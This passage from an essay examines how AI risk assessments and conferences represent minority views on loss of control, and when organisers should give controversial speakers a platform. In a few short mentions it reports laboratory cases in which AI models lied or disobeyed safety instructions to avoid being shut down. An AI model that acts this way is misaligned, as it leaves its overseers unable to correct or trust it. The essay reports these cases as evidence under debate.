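The 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but widely varying opinions about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Describing each view is much better than reporting a compromise between them, but "some" could mean five people or half the field, so readers couldn't tell which of the three views was rare.

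Bengio and colleagues also settled one disagreement by choosing which risks to cover. In 2026 they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so after wide consultation, and they expected a new United Nations panel to cover the broader concerns. But Bender and Gebru mainly object to which harms get attention, so a footnote on loss of control would not answer their complaint.

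### What climate scientists do differently

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, describes disagreement more precisely. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They generally add a probability only when confidence is high, using fixed terms such as "likely", which means at least 66%.

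The first two ratings need to be separate because experts can agree about something they have hardly studied. The table applies them to three claims about AI. The ratings are illustrative, and no panel has issued them.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Some models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down | Medium | High |
| Much more capable models would escape human control outside the laboratory | Limited | Low |
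| Large-scale loss of control is unlikely (the AAAI panel's view in 2009) | Limited | High |

As the third row shows, the AAAI panel's reassurance left out how strong the evidence was. If Horvitz and Selman had written "high agreement, limited evidence", an outsider would have known that the experts' agreement rested mostly on a shared impression. IPCC authors would probably decline to give any P(doom), because the evidence is too limited to support a number.

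Someone would still have to decide whose agreement counts, and a panel of safety researchers would rate the level of agreement differently from a panel of academics. The method is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and by then a judgement about AI models would be useless.

The IPCC has made serious mistakes of its own. In 2007 it projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it didn't think the available models could estimate it. It explained this in the text, but many readers remembered only the range. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* that year, that the wish for consensus had obscured the extreme possibilities. The next assessment included an estimate for faster ice flow and projected a rise of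 26 to 82 centimetres by the end of the century.

In this well-documented case, a consensus text obscured a serious possibility. The authors agreed on the part they could calculate, and that part became the headline, though nobody suppressed the glaciologists who were worried about the ice. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where researchers can measure how often a model disobeys in a test but not what a superhuman model would do.

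### The United Nations panel

The UN created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General picked 40 people from over 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

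These rules ensure a variety of nationalities and employers, but they don't mention opinions about AI or give a procedure for members who disagree. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed notes of dissenting opinions, along with an Advisory Council that could change the wording by a two-thirds vote. The General Assembly adopted neither idea. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel to write its own procedures.

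The panel elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at its first meeting on 3 March 2026. Less than four months later, it published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" that none of them need endorse in full. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous", but readers can't tell from this phrase how many of the 40 members disagreed.

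The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and on some subjects it does. On the economy, the members report both estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises about tenfold. They also write that some experts link AI to interference in recent elections, while others dispute the link.

They mention no such dispute about loss of control. They write that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight can't manage it adequately. They also list seven examples of areas where they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, energy use and biological weapons. The list leaves out the likelihood of losing control of AI, which seems at least as uncertain as the areas it includes.

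The panel has evidence for some of its claims, including laboratory cases in which models lied or disobeyed to avoid being shut down. But LeCun, who accepts that agents can do harmful things, blames bad engineering, and Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary controls can do much to limit the risk. A minister who relied on the panel would not learn of either argument. This is the clearest current example of an AI assessment leaving out a well-argued minority view, although nobody has shown that any of the 40 members held that view and failed to persuade the others.

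Some of the wording avoids the dispute. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both agree with that, because it doesn't give a probability. The open letter of 2015 united people in the same way.

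In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise this "smoothed broad consensus". They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and print competing scientific views with the basis for each. These requests are sensible and would be easy to meet. Their complaint that the panel puts catastrophic risk first and says little about the harms of existing systems is less convincing, because two of the panel's seven domains cover human rights, democracy, culture and children, while loss of control gets a few short passages.

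Salvaggio (2026) makes a narrower complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio points out that the panel also blames most harm from persuasive AI on decisions about design and deployment. His objection matters for the treatment of minority views because a definition can exclude a position without anyone arguing against it. Defining AI as something that acts makes it natural to ask whether it will obey, and the AI ethics community's question of who built it and for whose benefit becomes secondary.

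Governments may also give too much weight to agreement between the two assessments, which share people and sources. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the report and are members of the panel, which repeatedly cites the report. The agreement is still some evidence, since about 37 other people also had to accept the UN text, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

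### Printing the survey beside the text

AAAI's 2025 presidential panel, led by the society's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote chapters on 17 topics and included the results of a survey of 475 people from the AI community alongside its own text. Readers can therefore see how common each view was among the respondents and where the respondents disagreed with the panel.

In this survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 70% opposed halting AGI research until AGI can be fully controlled. Up to 30% therefore did not oppose a halt, a minority too large to call fringe within that group. A panel that gave its own account without survey results might have reported only that "most researchers" reject a halt.

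The respondents were volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general. Readers also can't tell from a percentage why people answered as they did. The 30% could include people who fear extinction, people who distrust the companies and people who had no opinion, and their best argument might be missing from the chapter.

| Assessment | Who chooses the experts | Who settles the text | How a minority view can appear |
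|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers, and the Chair appoints writers | The Chair | In a footnote or appendix, if a government's nominee holds it |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes, and the General Assembly appoints | The panel, by a method it has not explained | No stated procedure |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | AAAI's president | The panel | As a percentage in the survey |
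| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate, and IPCC officers select | The authors, but governments approve the summary line by line | As a rating of low or medium agreement |

Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the UN panel's findings need no approval from the UN, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so the panel's members do not have to negotiate wording with governments. The panel could still adopt a rule on dissent before its next annual report, which is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

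### Position papers

A conference doesn't have to produce an agreed text, so it can accept two papers that contradict each other. For most of the history of machine learning, though, a paper needed a new method, theorem or experiment, and an argument that AI might be dangerous had none of these. ICML, one of the field's largest conferences, opened a separate track for position papers in 2024. NeurIPS, which is larger, did the same in 2025.

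A position paper argues for a view about the field. The organisers tell reviewers to judge whether the position is clear and well supported, and whether the community would benefit from discussing it. Reviewers are not supposed to reject a paper because they disagree with it. ICML has also required authors to discuss credible alternative views. Under the 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report, writers should similarly acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively.

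In 2025 ICML accepted the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues. They argue that people could lose control gradually, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. When Krueger raised such fears in 2013, he met mostly mockery. ICML's position paper track also accepted a paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal.

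Acceptance means only that the reviewers thought a paper worth discussing. Reviewers are told to ignore their own opinions, but this is hard to do, because an argument for a conclusion they find absurd will probably seem weak to them. Organisers could check for this by asking each reviewer how far they agree with a paper's title before they read further. If reviewers who agree beforehand give the same papers much higher scores than those who disagree, the scores partly measure how popular the papers' positions are.

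### Workshops and keynotes

Before position tracks existed, contested subjects usually entered big conferences through workshops, and many still do. A few researchers propose a topic and a list of speakers, and the conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals. The organisers of each chosen workshop then pick the speakers and review short papers, which authors can usually publish elsewhere later. A bad workshop does little harm to the conference because it affects only one room for one day.

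Field and colleagues report that ICML 2026 had a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement. They found eight of their 25 interviewees through workshops at earlier conferences, with titles such as "Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision". The organisers presented this as an engineering goal, though a safety researcher would see it as a hazard. A topic can therefore gain acceptance while concern about its risks remains a minority view. High attendance at a workshop is also poor evidence of wider interest, because the people who attend already care about the topic.

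Keynotes carry more prestige than papers and involve less scrutiny. Conference chairs normally invite the speakers without anonymous review, and seldom publish their reasons or the names they considered. In October 2026 the conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES) gave a half-hour keynote to Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford. According to AIES's *Keynote Speakers*, her subject was how geopolitics, deregulation and AI hype threaten human rights. Unlike an ICML author, she did not have to include an "alternative views" section.

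A long run of keynotes might show that a conference is biased, but a single keynote can't. Suppose a third of a field holds some view, and the chairs choose ten keynote speakers without regard to it. The chance that none of the ten holds the view is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so its absence would be suspicious. If only one researcher in twenty holds the view, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Supporters of a rare view therefore can't infer much from never seeing a fellow supporter give a keynote, even over several years.

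### What codes of conduct cover

Most large AI conferences have a code of conduct, and AIES uses AAAI's. Such codes forbid harassment, intimidation and discrimination, and let organisers remove people who break the rules. They cover how participants treat each other, such as a speaker insulting a questioner, but not whether claims are true. A speaker who calmly puts the chance of extinction at 99.99%, or at zero, doesn't break them.

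Organisers therefore need a reason outside the code to drop a speaker for an opinion about AI, and they can't cite the code as proof that a talk is sound. Faggella's view that humanity should make way for machines is an awkward case, because some listeners may find it demeaning even though he is not singling out anyone in the room.

The codes also give organisers little help in deciding whether to invite speakers who are controversial for something other than AI. They mainly cover behaviour at the event and in its online spaces, so they may not apply to a racist remark from years ago, and organisers have to use their own judgement. The codes don't protect researchers from most of the consequences of dissent either. They typically forbid retaliation against someone who reports harassment, but a funder can drop a researcher over her keynote without breaking them.

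### Equal time for unequal cases

A programme can also err by making a weak view look as if half the field holds it. In January 2014 the American Physical Society held a workshop to review its statement on climate change and invited six climate scientists. Three broadly accepted the mainstream account, and the other three, Judith Curry, Richard Lindzen and John Christy, were well-known critics of it. A large literature review had found in 2013 that 97% of papers that took a position on the cause of global warming attributed it to people.

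Inviting three critics and three other speakers gave a badly misleading picture of scientific opinion. The even split was easier to defend as a way to test the evidence, because the critics needed enough time to make their case and the others needed enough time to answer. The society was not misled, and in 2015 it adopted a statement affirming the growing human influence on the climate. But a public audience that saw only the list of speakers could have concluded that scientists were evenly divided.

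Such a clear case is harder to find in AI, because the evidence about extinction doesn't favour either side as heavily. But a panel of only Yudkowsky and LeCun would still misrepresent opinion among researchers. At least 58% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero but below 90%, and neither speaker would represent them. Organisers who want to show the range of opinion should add a third speaker who thinks the risk is 5%. If they want to test the case for near-certain doom, a safety researcher who shares Yudkowsky's concern but thinks he is wrong might be a better opponent than LeCun.

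## What are the arguments for and against giving a controversial speaker a platform?

Looking for the right opponent for Yudkowsky assumes that he should be given a platform. No-platforming means refusing or withdrawing a place to speak because of someone's views or conduct. The name dates from the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students adopted a policy of barring the fascist National Front from speaking on campuses. Student campaigns have since used the tactic against a much wider range of people, including feminists, human rights campaigners and mainstream politicians (Simpson and Srinivasan, *No Platforming*, 2018).

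Most philosophers who write about this focus on universities, while many AI events are run by scientific societies, companies or volunteers. Nobody has a right to give a keynote at these events. A conference with ten speaking slots leaves out almost everyone in the field, and leaving someone out is no-platforming only if the reason is their views or conduct.

### Reasons to invite

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for letting people attack accepted opinions. Sokal (2026), in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"*, uses them against no-platforming:

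1. The accepted opinion may be false.
2. If it is mostly true, a dissenter may supply the part that is missing.
3. Even if it is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged won't understand the reasons for it.
4. People are entitled to be confident in an opinion only if others have been free to attack it and have failed.

Mill concluded that even someone who is sure that a speaker is wrong has good reason to let others hear him. The case for inviting the speaker also requires that a real dissenter do more good than an opponent's summary of his view. Mill believed this, and Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, cite some evidence for it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had small groups discuss, by computer, how much compensation an injured person should get. One member, working for the experimenters, argued from a script for a higher sum than the others wanted. Some groups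 thought she meant it, while others knew she was playing devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter listed more thoughts on both sides than those who had faced the devil's advocate.

The experiment had only 47 participants, and having more thoughts doesn't necessarily mean reaching a better answer. Still, the result fits Karnofsky's experience. In 2012 he tried to guess the AI researchers' best counterargument, but none of the critics he later read used the one he guessed.

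Someone can accept all four of Mill's reasons and still doubt that they justify giving a speaker a platform. The historian Raul Hilberg thought that Holocaust deniers had unintentionally helped historians by making them gather more evidence. But historians could answer the deniers' published claims without inviting them to a seminar, and Sokal, who tells the story, doesn't conclude that historians should have invited them. Similarly, anyone who wants Yudkowsky's case in his own words can buy his book. Mill's argument for a platform is therefore strongest when the audience is unlikely to find a good version of the view elsewhere and someone will be there to answer it. His third and fourth reasons give little support for a keynote without questions.

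Supporters of open invitations also point out that experts have often rejected ideas that later succeeded, and couldn't tell at the time which ones would. If experts had denied all such ideas a platform, some of the successes would have come later or not at all. Neural networks are an example from AI. Sokal adds Albert Einstein, who was an unknown patent clerk of 26 when he revised the most firmly established theory in physics. Sokal also mentions the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which a group of scientists labelled a conspiracy theory in 2020. Virologists now widely consider it plausible, though probably less likely than a natural origin, so it was dismissed too early but hasn't been proved right.

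People forget most of the fringe views that failed, so the successes they remember are a biased sample. Suppose a field faces 1,000 fringe views, 10 of which are right, and the organisers' fairly good screening passes 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. They would accept 8 right views and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted view would have a 7.5% chance of being right (8/107). That can be well worth an hour if the view concerns the survival of humanity, but it doesn't justify telling the audience that contrarians usually turn out to be right. Einstein didn't need a keynote, because the editors of a leading journal accepted his paper, so his case supports keeping submissions open to unknown people more than inviting them to speak.

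Excluding a speaker can also make the public distrust the institution. Peters and Nottelmann argue that a rejected speaker can claim the institution silenced him for political reasons, and that people who believe him will doubt its findings on other subjects, such as vaccines. In *Not Up for Debate*, Xin (2026) thinks this is a reason for caution when much of the public doesn't accept the evidence, even if all the good evidence is on one side. She also concedes that there is little direct evidence on the effects of no-platforming.

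The philosopher Neil Levy defends no-platforming in some cases but accepts that it can make martyrs of the people excluded. In comments under *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (Levy, 2019), he also describes the opposite risk of giving people a platform: creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just to be able to say they had them. He thinks it is partly an empirical question whether excluding speakers or hosting them gives their views more legitimacy, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue. Nobody has measured this for views on AI risk.

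The last reason to invite a controversial speaker is that giving in to a campaign against them hands the choice to people who may know nothing about the subject, and encourages others to try the same. A campaign's force depends on how many people are angry and how much trouble they can cause, which has little to do with whether the speaker is worth hearing. According to Sokal, most people who sign open letters demanding that a journal retract a paper have no expertise in its subject, and some haven't read it. One journal withdrew a 2017 article defending colonialism after credible threats of violence.

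People can also be afraid to speak when nobody has threatened them. Sokal cites a survey in which 470 American psychology professors rated how likely ten taboo statements were to be true and how afraid they would be to share their opinions. The more a professor believed a statement, the more afraid they tended to be (correlations ran from 0.25 to 0.56). A field will look more united than it is when those who hold taboo views are more afraid to share them.

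Outside pressure can carry information. Simpson and Srinivasan imagine a university that invites a historian to address its graduates without knowing that he is regarded as a crank. Students protest, and the managers ask the university's own historians, who confirm that he is a crank. The protest prompted the managers' decision, but they based it on the historians' assessment. Organisers can check whether they are responding to information or to pressure by asking whether they would have done the same if one person had privately sent them the same facts.

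### Levy's argument that an invitation is evidence

Levy's case against some invitations relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a claim or speaker is. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get £34 and £36, each should become less confident, although neither has found a mistake. Levy applies the idea to speakers as follows:

1. An invitation from a selective venue is evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere, and listeners are rational to treat it that way.
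2. Rebutting the speaker's claims doesn't cancel this evidence, because the rebuttal is about the claims and the invitation is about the speaker.
3. If the speaker's view is false, the evidence is misleading.
4. So organisers who know that a view is false have a reason not to invite someone to argue for it.

The second premise explains why a brilliant question from the floor, or a "balancing" speaker the following week, doesn't undo the effect. Levy thinks only facts about the speaker or her hosts can do that, for example that she is the dean's cousin, that the oil industry funds her, or that the people who invited her aren't credible. In the journal version, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (Levy, 2019), he calls the argument a powerful consideration that others can outweigh.

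Organisers can make an invitation less of an endorsement by explaining why they chose the speaker. To use invented figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an unfamiliar speaker is worth taking seriously, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that organisers are three times as likely to invite a speaker who is worth taking seriously as one who isn't. The invitation raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the organisers announce that they picked her because she was willing to argue the unpopular side, the invitation might multiply the odds by only 1.25, which gives 24%. An honest explanation should remove much of the misleading evidence, but only for people who hear it, which excludes those who see only a photograph of her behind the conference's logo.

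Peters and Nottelmann reply that refusing someone a platform is higher-order evidence too. Someone who learns that a conference invites speakers from only one side should put less trust in the agreement among them. They also doubt that organisers know which views are false. In one of the experiments they cite, people who were good at mathematics made more mistakes when the correct answer conflicted with their politics. Controversial speakers mostly hold views that provoke this kind of mistake.

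This second reply is especially strong for AI risk. Levy's conclusion depends on the organisers knowing that the view is false, and nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction. His argument therefore gives them no reason to refuse Yudkowsky or LeCun because of their conclusions. It does support the narrower complaint that a keynote lends credibility to a speaker's probability estimate as well as to the reasoning behind it, and the evidence justifies neither 99.99% nor zero. An organiser who uses Levy's argument against one extreme therefore has to use it against the other.

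### Which discipline's standards?

Simpson and Srinivasan distinguish academic freedom from free speech. People who think the Earth is flat may say so in public. But universities exist for teaching and research, which require experts to sort good work from bad, as they do when they referee a paper or choose a syllabus. Guest lectures help shape the culture in which teaching and research take place. Simpson and Srinivasan conclude that a university may refuse speakers who fall far below a discipline's standards, if that discipline's experts, rather than donors or managers, make the judgement.

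By this reasoning, a university can turn away an oil-company lobbyist who misrepresents climate science, but not a competent economist who opposes welfare programmes, even if most of her colleagues disagree with her. Simpson and Srinivasan accept that their test gives no clear answer when experts within a discipline disagree about its standards, or when one discipline considers a question settled and another considers it open.

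Sokal objects that agreement among experts isn't enough to justify excluding a speaker. Biology departments today can cite a consensus for not inviting creationists, but Soviet departments around 1950 could also cite one for not inviting geneticists. The Soviet consensus existed because people who disagreed with Trofim Lysenko, the regime's favoured biologist, could lose their jobs or their lives. Sokal wants gatekeepers to judge a speaker's methods and evidence, whether or not they like her conclusion. He also thinks no discipline should be able to keep a speaker off campus if another considers her competent. Simpson and Srinivasan consider this rule but worry that it would let philosophers, who treat almost every question as open, undermine other disciplines' standards.

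AI risk is a hard case of both kinds, since at least three disciplines have a claim to judge it:

- **Machine learning** can certify that a speaker understands how people build and test today's systems. It has no agreed method for forecasting systems far more capable than these, and its members disagree widely about extinction.
- **Philosophy** can check whether an argument is valid and whether its terms are clear. It can't say how likely the premises about technology are.
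- **Risk analysis** has methods for estimating the chance of rare accidents, such as breaking an accident into steps and using records of past failures to estimate each one. Nobody has such records for superhuman AI.

The choice of discipline largely decides who passes. LeCun and Hinton easily meet the standards of machine learning, but Bostrom doesn't. He does meet those of philosophy, whereas LeCun and Hinton would have to show that they can argue a case as well as build systems. A strict risk analyst might reject all three for lack of data. Sokal favours requiring approval from only one discipline, a test that few well-known speakers on either side would fail. It could still exclude someone who misreports what a model did in a published experiment and refuses to correct it, whichever conclusion that person supports.

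Simpson and Srinivasan also suggest that students can sometimes correct their teachers, because they are less attached to a discipline's habits. They use this point to defend student campaigns to exclude speakers, but it can also support including them. Krueger was a student when he argued about extinction with Bengio, who now shares his concern.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. The even split of speakers at the American Physical Society's climate workshop is an example. Audiences often can't assess technical claims, so they take cues from the format, and an event can misinform them even if everything the speakers say is true. Xin cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's worry that such debates can undermine trust in genuine experts. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found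 that just over half of a sample of American newspaper articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation, although scientists overwhelmingly blamed human activity.

Anyone who accuses a panel on AI of false balance has to say what the correct balance is, and that depends on whose opinions the panel should represent. Suppose a panel of five should represent the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. Of these, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which would entitle them to 1.9 seats. At most about 6% can have given it a 90% chance or more, which would entitle them to 0.3 of a seat. A proportional panel would therefore usually include nobody who thinks such an outcome is nearly certain, and Mill would object that the other panelists most needed to hear from such a person.

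Organisers of a five-person panel can't fully show the range of opinion and also test the case for near-certain doom. If they choose to test the case, the moderator can take a minute at the start to read out the survey figures, which corrects the impression of an even split, at least for people in the room. Leaving out all dissenters can also mislead an audience, since five panellists who agree make the matter seem settled.

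### Speakers who demean part of the audience

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that a university can betray its paying students by inviting a speaker who insults them. Stoutenburg (2019), in a review of Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, says this argument works only if the students' relationship with the university creates special obligations towards them, and the university breaks those obligations by showing respect to the speaker.

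Fantl limits the argument against inviting a speaker to cases where the hosts know that what the speaker says is both false and demeaning. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024), he argues that anyone who calls such an invitation permissible has to deny knowing that the speech is false and demeaning, even if they insist that defending the invitation implies nothing about their own opinions.

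Stoutenburg finds both conditions implausible. He thinks students see themselves more as customers than as members of a family, and that hosts can invite a guest without honouring him. For example, when Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, spoke at Columbia University, the university's president introduced him by condemning his denial of the Holocaust and support for terrorism. Peters and Nottelmann similarly think that students have less reason to feel betrayed if the hosts explain that they want students to practise answering the speaker.

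These replies work better for a hostile debate than for most conferences. Few organisers would denounce a keynote speaker while introducing him, and attendees get no practice in answering his offensive claims if he has come to talk about something else. Organisers who adopt a code of conduct that forbids discrimination also take on an obligation to their attendees, even if those attendees are only customers.

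Xin raises a problem that should also trouble Mill's supporters. People who expect hostility often keep quiet, and prejudice can stop others from believing them when they do speak. An event that adds one unusual opinion could therefore lose several others. The size of this loss will vary, and in *Cancel Wars* (2023), Ben-Porath suggests weighing such claims by asking who is speaking, to whom, and with what justification.

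A broader appeal to harm is a weaker argument, even according to Simpson and Srinivasan, who defend some no-platforming. Organisers would have to show that the speech causes serious harm, that the speaker is responsible for it, and that the speech doesn't deserve protection anyway. People will dispute each step according to their politics. In the AI debate, both sides could use the argument to exclude each other. Huang says that predictions of doom could scare young people out of going to college, and a safety researcher could say that LeCun's reassurances might help get everyone killed. Frightening or reassuring an audience is also different from demeaning it. Faggella's hope for a successor to humanity comes closer to demeaning it, but that hope rests partly on a value judgement, so organisers would struggle to show that they know it is false.

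### From a ticket to special-guest billing

There is more than one way to be at an event, though people often overlook this when they argue about whether someone should be there. Levy holds in his later chapter *Refusing Debate* that a topic can be more open to debate in some forums than in others. The same is true of the places within one event. The table shows how strongly each consideration applies to five of them.

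| Place | Evidence of the speaker's credibility | Disciplinary standards | False balance | Cost to people the speaker demeans | Benefit of hearing dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Almost none | Irrelevant | None | Mostly depends on behaviour at the event | Some, through questions and conversation |
| Accepted paper | Some, mainly for the paper | Apply directly | Little | Low, unless the paper is demeaning | High, because others can check the argument |
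| Panel seat | Moderate | Apply to the panel's subject | Greatest risk | Moderate | High, if the others can answer |
| Keynote | High | Apply to the talk | Little from a single talk | High | Depends on time for questions |
| Special guest | High, and for the person as a whole | Hard to apply without a talk | Little | High | Low, unless the guest also speaks |

Levy thinks that buying a ticket gives a person no credibility, because ticket buyers select themselves. His argument therefore gives no reason to refuse to sell someone a ticket, and neither do Simpson and Srinivasan's standards. Threats or harassment are reasons to refuse. The case is different if admission is selective or the organisers recruited the person to attend.

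Reviewers can judge a submitted paper without knowing who wrote it. When they do, they vouch for the paper and hardly at all for the author's other opinions. Submission is the best route for fringe views that might be right, because it is open to people whom no organiser would think of inviting.

Panel seats and keynote slots are scarce, so choosing one speaker means turning down others. A panel has the advantage that someone can reply on the spot. Peters and Nottelmann accept that cranks can hijack a lecture more easily than a discussion with an expert present, and that hosts may sometimes have good reason to refuse someone a lecture but allow them to join such a discussion.

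The arguments for inviting a controversial person are weakest for a special guest, whose name and photograph the organisers use to sell tickets. The billing honours the person rather than a particular piece of work. If the guest gives no talk, Mill's reasons for hearing unpopular views hardly apply, because the audience has no argument to test. Organisers who drop the billing but still sell the person a ticket therefore give up very little of what Mill cared about.

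It also matters how close the talk is to the controversy and who else is on the programme. One speaker with offensive opinions among fifty others may be a coincidence, but five would look like a policy. Peters and Nottelmann similarly recommend looking at everyone an institution has invited, since a university that has hosted several speakers of one kind can refuse another of that kind without seeming biased. They conclude that no-platforming poses a dilemma because nobody has shown whether it does more good or harm to knowledge. The dilemma is less severe for an organiser who can offer a panel seat instead of a keynote than for one who can only offer a lecture or nothing.

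### Refusing to share a stage

Sometimes organisers are willing to host both speakers, but one declines to appear with the other, usually because a joint appearance would make them look like equals. Creationists wanted that effect from their debates with famous scientists.

Fantl goes further and thinks that a person who knows an argument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, meaning with a willingness to change her mind if she can't find the flaw. He thinks engaging closed-mindedly is often no better, since she would have to either hide her attitude, which is deceptive, or reveal it, which puts people off. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that people can engage closed-mindedly without serious deception. When false and possibly dangerous beliefs are spreading, she sees good reason to engage with at least some of the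 people who hold them.

Fantl's advice is for people who know that their opponent is wrong, and few participants in the AI debate can claim to know that about their opponents' views on extinction. They may have other reasons to decline a debate, such as lack of time or dislike of the format. Pinker turned down a competitive debate with Alexander but wrote a long essay on the subject, so readers can still compare their arguments.

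If nine out of ten researchers with a widely held view decline to debate it, the organisers will get the tenth, who may simply enjoy arguing more than the others. The audience will then hear a poor case for what most of the field believes, though none of the researchers who declined intended this.

A speaker who refuses to appear with someone is deciding how to use her own time, but if she threatens to withdraw unless he is dropped, she is also trying to make the organisers' decision. Sokal thinks anyone has the right to refuse, though it is often unwise, and that this gives nobody a right to censor speakers whom others have invited. Organisers can often put the two speakers in separate sessions. If she still insists that he be dropped, they should ask, as with any other pressure, whether her reasons would have persuaded them without the threat.

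### Three invitations

The organisers of a large machine-learning conference might consider inviting a self-taught writer who has argued for years that superhuman AI will kill everyone. Mill's argument supports inviting him, because most of the audience will have met his case only in summaries by people who reject it. Levy's argument gives no reason to exclude him for his conclusion, because nobody knows it to be false. But a solo keynote at this conference would suggest expertise in machine learning that he doesn't have. A panel with a well-prepared opponent would mostly avoid that false impression, especially if the programme accurately describes him as a writer whose estimate of the risk is far higher than most researchers'. Simpson and Srinivasan's test can't settle the matter until someone decides which discipline is relevant, though machine-learning researchers could reject him if he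 got basic facts about training wrong. A keynote would mislead far fewer people at a conference about AI risk, where the audience already knows who he is and what others think of him. Fear of looking ridiculous is a poor reason to refuse him at either event.

Suppose the same conference is considering a prize-winning scientist who sees no risk of extinction. If she presents a new learning method, none of the arguments against platforming applies, because her opinion about extinction has no bearing on the talk. If her title is "Why AI will never threaten humanity", she is in much the same position as the writer, because she won her prize for advances in AI, not for forecasts about far more capable systems. The invitation may add little to her credibility, since people already trust her, although Peters and Nottelmann note that even a small boost can matter if the audience is very large. The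 organisers should therefore give her an opponent or a long period for questions too. If they would require this of the writer but not of her, they are treating her prize as if it settled the question the session is about.

The third candidate is a competent researcher who would speak about testing language models but is notorious for claiming that some races are innately less intelligent than others. The arguments for hearing dissent barely apply to him, since he wouldn't present the disputed claims and nobody would get to rebut them. He would give a good talk on testing, and the organisers should ask how many other people could do the same. Machine-learning experts would find him competent, so Simpson and Srinivasan's test doesn't exclude him from speaking on this subject. If he proposed to speak about AI and human intelligence, his claims about race would become relevant, and the organisers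 would need geneticists and psychologists to judge them.

The main argument against giving him a platform is the harm to the people he demeans, some of whom may stay away or say less. This argument is weakest against letting him attend or present a paper that passed anonymous review, and the organisers should normally allow both if he behaves properly. It is strong against a keynote, because they could honour someone else and lose little. Billing him as a special guest would be even harder to defend, because it would celebrate him in general and not his work on testing. A panel seat is a closer decision that depends on how much he would add and exactly what he has said. A remark he made twenty years ago and has since withdrawn should count for much less than one he repeats every week.

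This reasoning is risky because almost anyone who has written a lot has written something that others find offensive, and an opponent can go looking for it. The organisers can limit that risk by deciding in advance how serious and how recent a statement has to be to count against a speaker, and by applying the same rule to people they like. They should also check a speaker's record before sending an invitation. Withdrawing one in public does more harm than never sending it, since it gives the speaker a grievance and the organisers' critics a victory. If the claims come to light only after the announcement, the organisers should at least show the speaker what they have found and hear his answer before they decide.

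## What happened when event organisers had to decide?

### Effective Altruism Munich and Robin Hanson, 2020

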